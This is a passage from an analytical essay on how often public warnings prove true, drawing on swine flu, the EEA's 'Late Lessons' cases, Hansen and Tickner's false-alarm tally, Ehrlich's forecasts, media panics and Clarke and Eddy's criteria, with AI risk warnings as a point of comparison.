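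The 1976 swine flu scare, described earlier, is the opposite case. The virus didn't return anywhere in the world that winter. The American vaccination campaign can't explain its absence from other countries, so the epidemic was evidently not coming.

The same difficulty will arise with Anthropic's six-week delay. If no disaster follows, one side can say the delay worked and the other that it was unnecessary. A public list of faults the company found and repaired in those weeks would help settle the question, as the failed tests did for the Year 2000 bug.

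### Audits of warnings

The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, published two large collections of case histories called *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* in 2001 and 2013. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* says that the editors asked each author when the first credible warning came and what the authorities did about it. Slides by CHE (2013), a health and environment network, list asbestos, leaded petrol, X-rays and mad cow disease among the subjects. In 1898, a British factory inspector reported that asbestos dust was harmful, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

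These histories can show how authorities miss warnings but not how often, because the editors chose nearly all of them as examples of missed warnings. For the 2001 volume, the editors also invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable. The European Environment Agency later acknowledged this gap and set out to fill it in the second volume.

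In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms. They found them by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected danger and later evidence gave scientists "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the danger didn't exist. A tally of their case list gives these results:

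| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 28 | Acid rain |
| Not yet settled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution could create another danger | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the 28 real dangers was the loss of the ozone layer, which a book published in 1994 had listed among exaggerated fears.

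Swine flu was one of the four false alarms. Another was saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in people. The third was food irradiation, which kills bacteria. American regulators were slow to approve it, although expert committees kept finding it safe for consumers. The fourth was a maize disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the disease to ruin much of the harvest, as it had the year before. The disease returned but did far less damage.

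False alarms can be costly. The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme cost more than $100 million, and the government paid another $83 million in compensation after more than 4,100 lawsuits. By mid-December 1976, doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare paralysing illness, six of them fatal, and the illness was more common among people who had received the vaccine.

Four out of 88 is a very low rate, but it depends on the definition of a false alarm. Counting only the 28 real dangers and the 4 false alarms, the share is 12.5 per cent. Millions of parents believed that the MMR vaccine might cause autism, so that scare was a false alarm in the ordinary sense even though no regulator restricted the vaccine. Adding all 11 cases in which regulators never acted would raise the share to 15 out of 43, or 35 per cent. That is too high, because some of the 11 were real dangers, such as the Dalkon Shield,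 a contraceptive device that injured many women.

Critics can also object to the publisher, the European Environment Agency, which was hardly neutral. Its *More or less precaution?* blames opposition to precaution on vested interests and on scientists who demand too much proof. But Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had already published the analysis in a scientific journal, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Many of the alleged false alarms also came from critics of regulation. One source was the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which claims that some of the people who raised these alarms knew or should have known that there was no risk. Many of the alleged false alarms turned out to be real dangers, even though critics of regulation had every reason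 to pick their clearest examples.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticizes the researchers more convincingly for often calling a danger real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, and statistical associations as proven causes. Some verdicts are questionable in the other direction. Hansen and Tickner list mad cow disease as unsettled, although people had already died of it and their own publisher had presented it as a missed alarm. Mobile phones now look more like a false alarm, because a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer.

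Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed ones. Their evidence can't support this, because the European Environment Agency deliberately collected cases of missed alarms, while Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases came from a search for false ones. Comparing the two rates would require a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew which were true.

Mazur took 31 cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, who had collected public controversies about technology while many were still unresolved. Mazur later judged 58 per cent of the warnings valid and 42 per cent not, so believing them all or dismissing them all would have been a poor policy. Resources reports that warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if they came from officials or campaigners. They were also more likely to be true if they did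 not appear amid a wave of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or campaigners promoted heavily were right as often as the rest, which is some evidence against the marketing argument.

### Famine, metal prices and new media

The best-known failed warning of the past century is Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction, in *The Population Bomb* (1968), that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed several million people in that decade, but the world's death rate fell, and food production grew faster than the population. New varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests in India and elsewhere.

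Ehrlich had written that the famine deaths would occur despite any emergency programme, so he was wrong about what prevention could achieve. The outcome could still be called successful prevention, since plant breeders were trying to avert those famines.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, $200 worth of each, and the loser would pay the inflation-adjusted change in their combined price by 1990. The world's population had grown by more than 800 million by then, but the metals had become much cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

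Paul Ehrlich's lost bet with Julian Simon over metal prices, which optimists often cite as proof that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity, is only one result. Economists who later tried the same bet on other ten-year periods found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Metal prices are also a poor guide to famine. Ehrlich's starvation forecast is the more serious failure because it was specific and had a deadline.

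Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, places warnings about AI in the same tradition as earlier warnings about new media. People feared that the printing press would flood society with information, that exciting radio programmes would stop children from doing their homework, and that television would make American culture more vulgar. In his account, these sceptics often lost credibility when the public realised that they were defending their own interests, whereas the people who warn about AI come from many countries and professions, and some of them would lose money if governments regulated it strictly.

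Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, described in 2020 how panics about new media repeat themselves. Parents and commentators become alarmed about a new medium, and politicians ask scientists whether it is harmful. The scientists start almost from scratch, without building on research about the previous medium. Before they have a clear answer, a newer medium arrives and attention shifts to it. One of her examples is a 1941 study whose author considered more than half of the children she examined to be severely addicted to radio crime dramas and films.

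Orben argues that research on new media starts too late and learns too little, without claiming that every new medium is harmless. Many of these warnings therefore belong with Hansen and Tickner's unsettled cases, since people lost interest before anyone had established whether the medium was harmful. They also make a poor reference class for warnings of extinction, because the people who worried about radio dramas, for example, did not expect them to end civilisation.

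### The record of optimists

Researchers have also scored some optimistic forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel of experts judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80 per cent of those in computers and communications had. Kahn and Wiener foresaw home computers that would communicate with the outside world, but they also expected people to hibernate for months and artificial moons to light the night.

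This record is a little worse than that of Mazur's warnings, but the two percentages measure different things. A forecast that something will be invented by 2000 is wrong if it arrives in 2005, but a warning about asbestos has no deadline and counts as right no matter when people notice the deaths. Kahn and Wiener were also predicting what people would invent rather than whether it would be safe.

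Computing forecasts have a good record, but forecasts about artificial intelligence were long an exception. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong by decades. More recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI.

Reassurances are harder to score than warnings. Every missed alarm in *Late Lessons* is also a failed reassurance, such as the British government's claim that beef was safe. But doctors who said that the MMR vaccine didn't cause autism were right, and so were the committees that approved irradiated food. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of reassurances before the outcomes were known, as Lawless did for warnings, so we can't say which are right more often.

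### Recognising a warning that deserves a hearing

Richard Clarke, who was in charge of counterterrorism at the White House, tried to warn the government about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R. P. Eddy, another former security official, looked for signs that could help governments recognise a sound warning early. They studied people whose warnings had gone unheeded, such as Ivor van Heerden, who said that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, and Harry Markopolos, who told regulators that the financier Bernard Madoff was running a fraud.

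According to Clarke and Eddy, people whose warnings turn out to be right are usually recognised experts who rely on data, question accepted views and feel personally responsible for raising the alarm. Their warnings often concern something that has never happened before and sounds outlandish. Clarke and Eddy add that critics may have a professional stake in the accepted view or say that the problem can wait, while the officials who must decide may each assume that someone else is responsible.

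These descriptions are plausible, but Clarke and Eddy drew them from people who had already proved right. A trait helps to identify good warnings only if it is less common among people who are wrong. Suppose that 90 per cent of people who give true warnings are experts with data, but so are 60 per cent of those who give false ones. If a warning starts with the 1.9 per cent chance from Laplace's rule, learning that it comes from such an expert raises this to only

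(0.019 × 0.9)/(0.019 × 0.9 + 0.981 × 0.6) ≈ 2.8 per cent.

Ehrlich would have done well on most of the criteria. He was a professor of biology, he cited statistics on population and food, he felt a duty to speak out, and many of his critics were economists with a different theory to defend. The officials behind the swine flu vaccine were also experts with data.

Mazur compared true warnings with false ones and found that warnings from established scientific institutions were more reliable, which supports one of the criteria. By that standard, Hinton and Bengio deserve more attention than a self-taught writer such as Yudkowsky, even when all three say the same thing. But a strict rule would have excluded Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) did most to alert the public to the dangers of the pesticide DDT, because she had some scientific training but no research post. The criteria are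 therefore more useful for deciding whose argument to examine first than whom to believe. Examining an argument takes little effort, so it doesn't matter much if many of those examined turn out to be wrong.

Clarke and Eddy also applied their criteria to seven people whose warnings were still unresolved in 2017, which is a fairer test. They included Yudkowsky on AI, James Hansen on sea level, Alan Robock on nuclear winter and the journalist Laurie Garrett on pandemics. Garrett's warning came true three years later with Covid-19, but many experts had also expected a pandemic, so Clarke and Eddy could have picked her with little help from their criteria.
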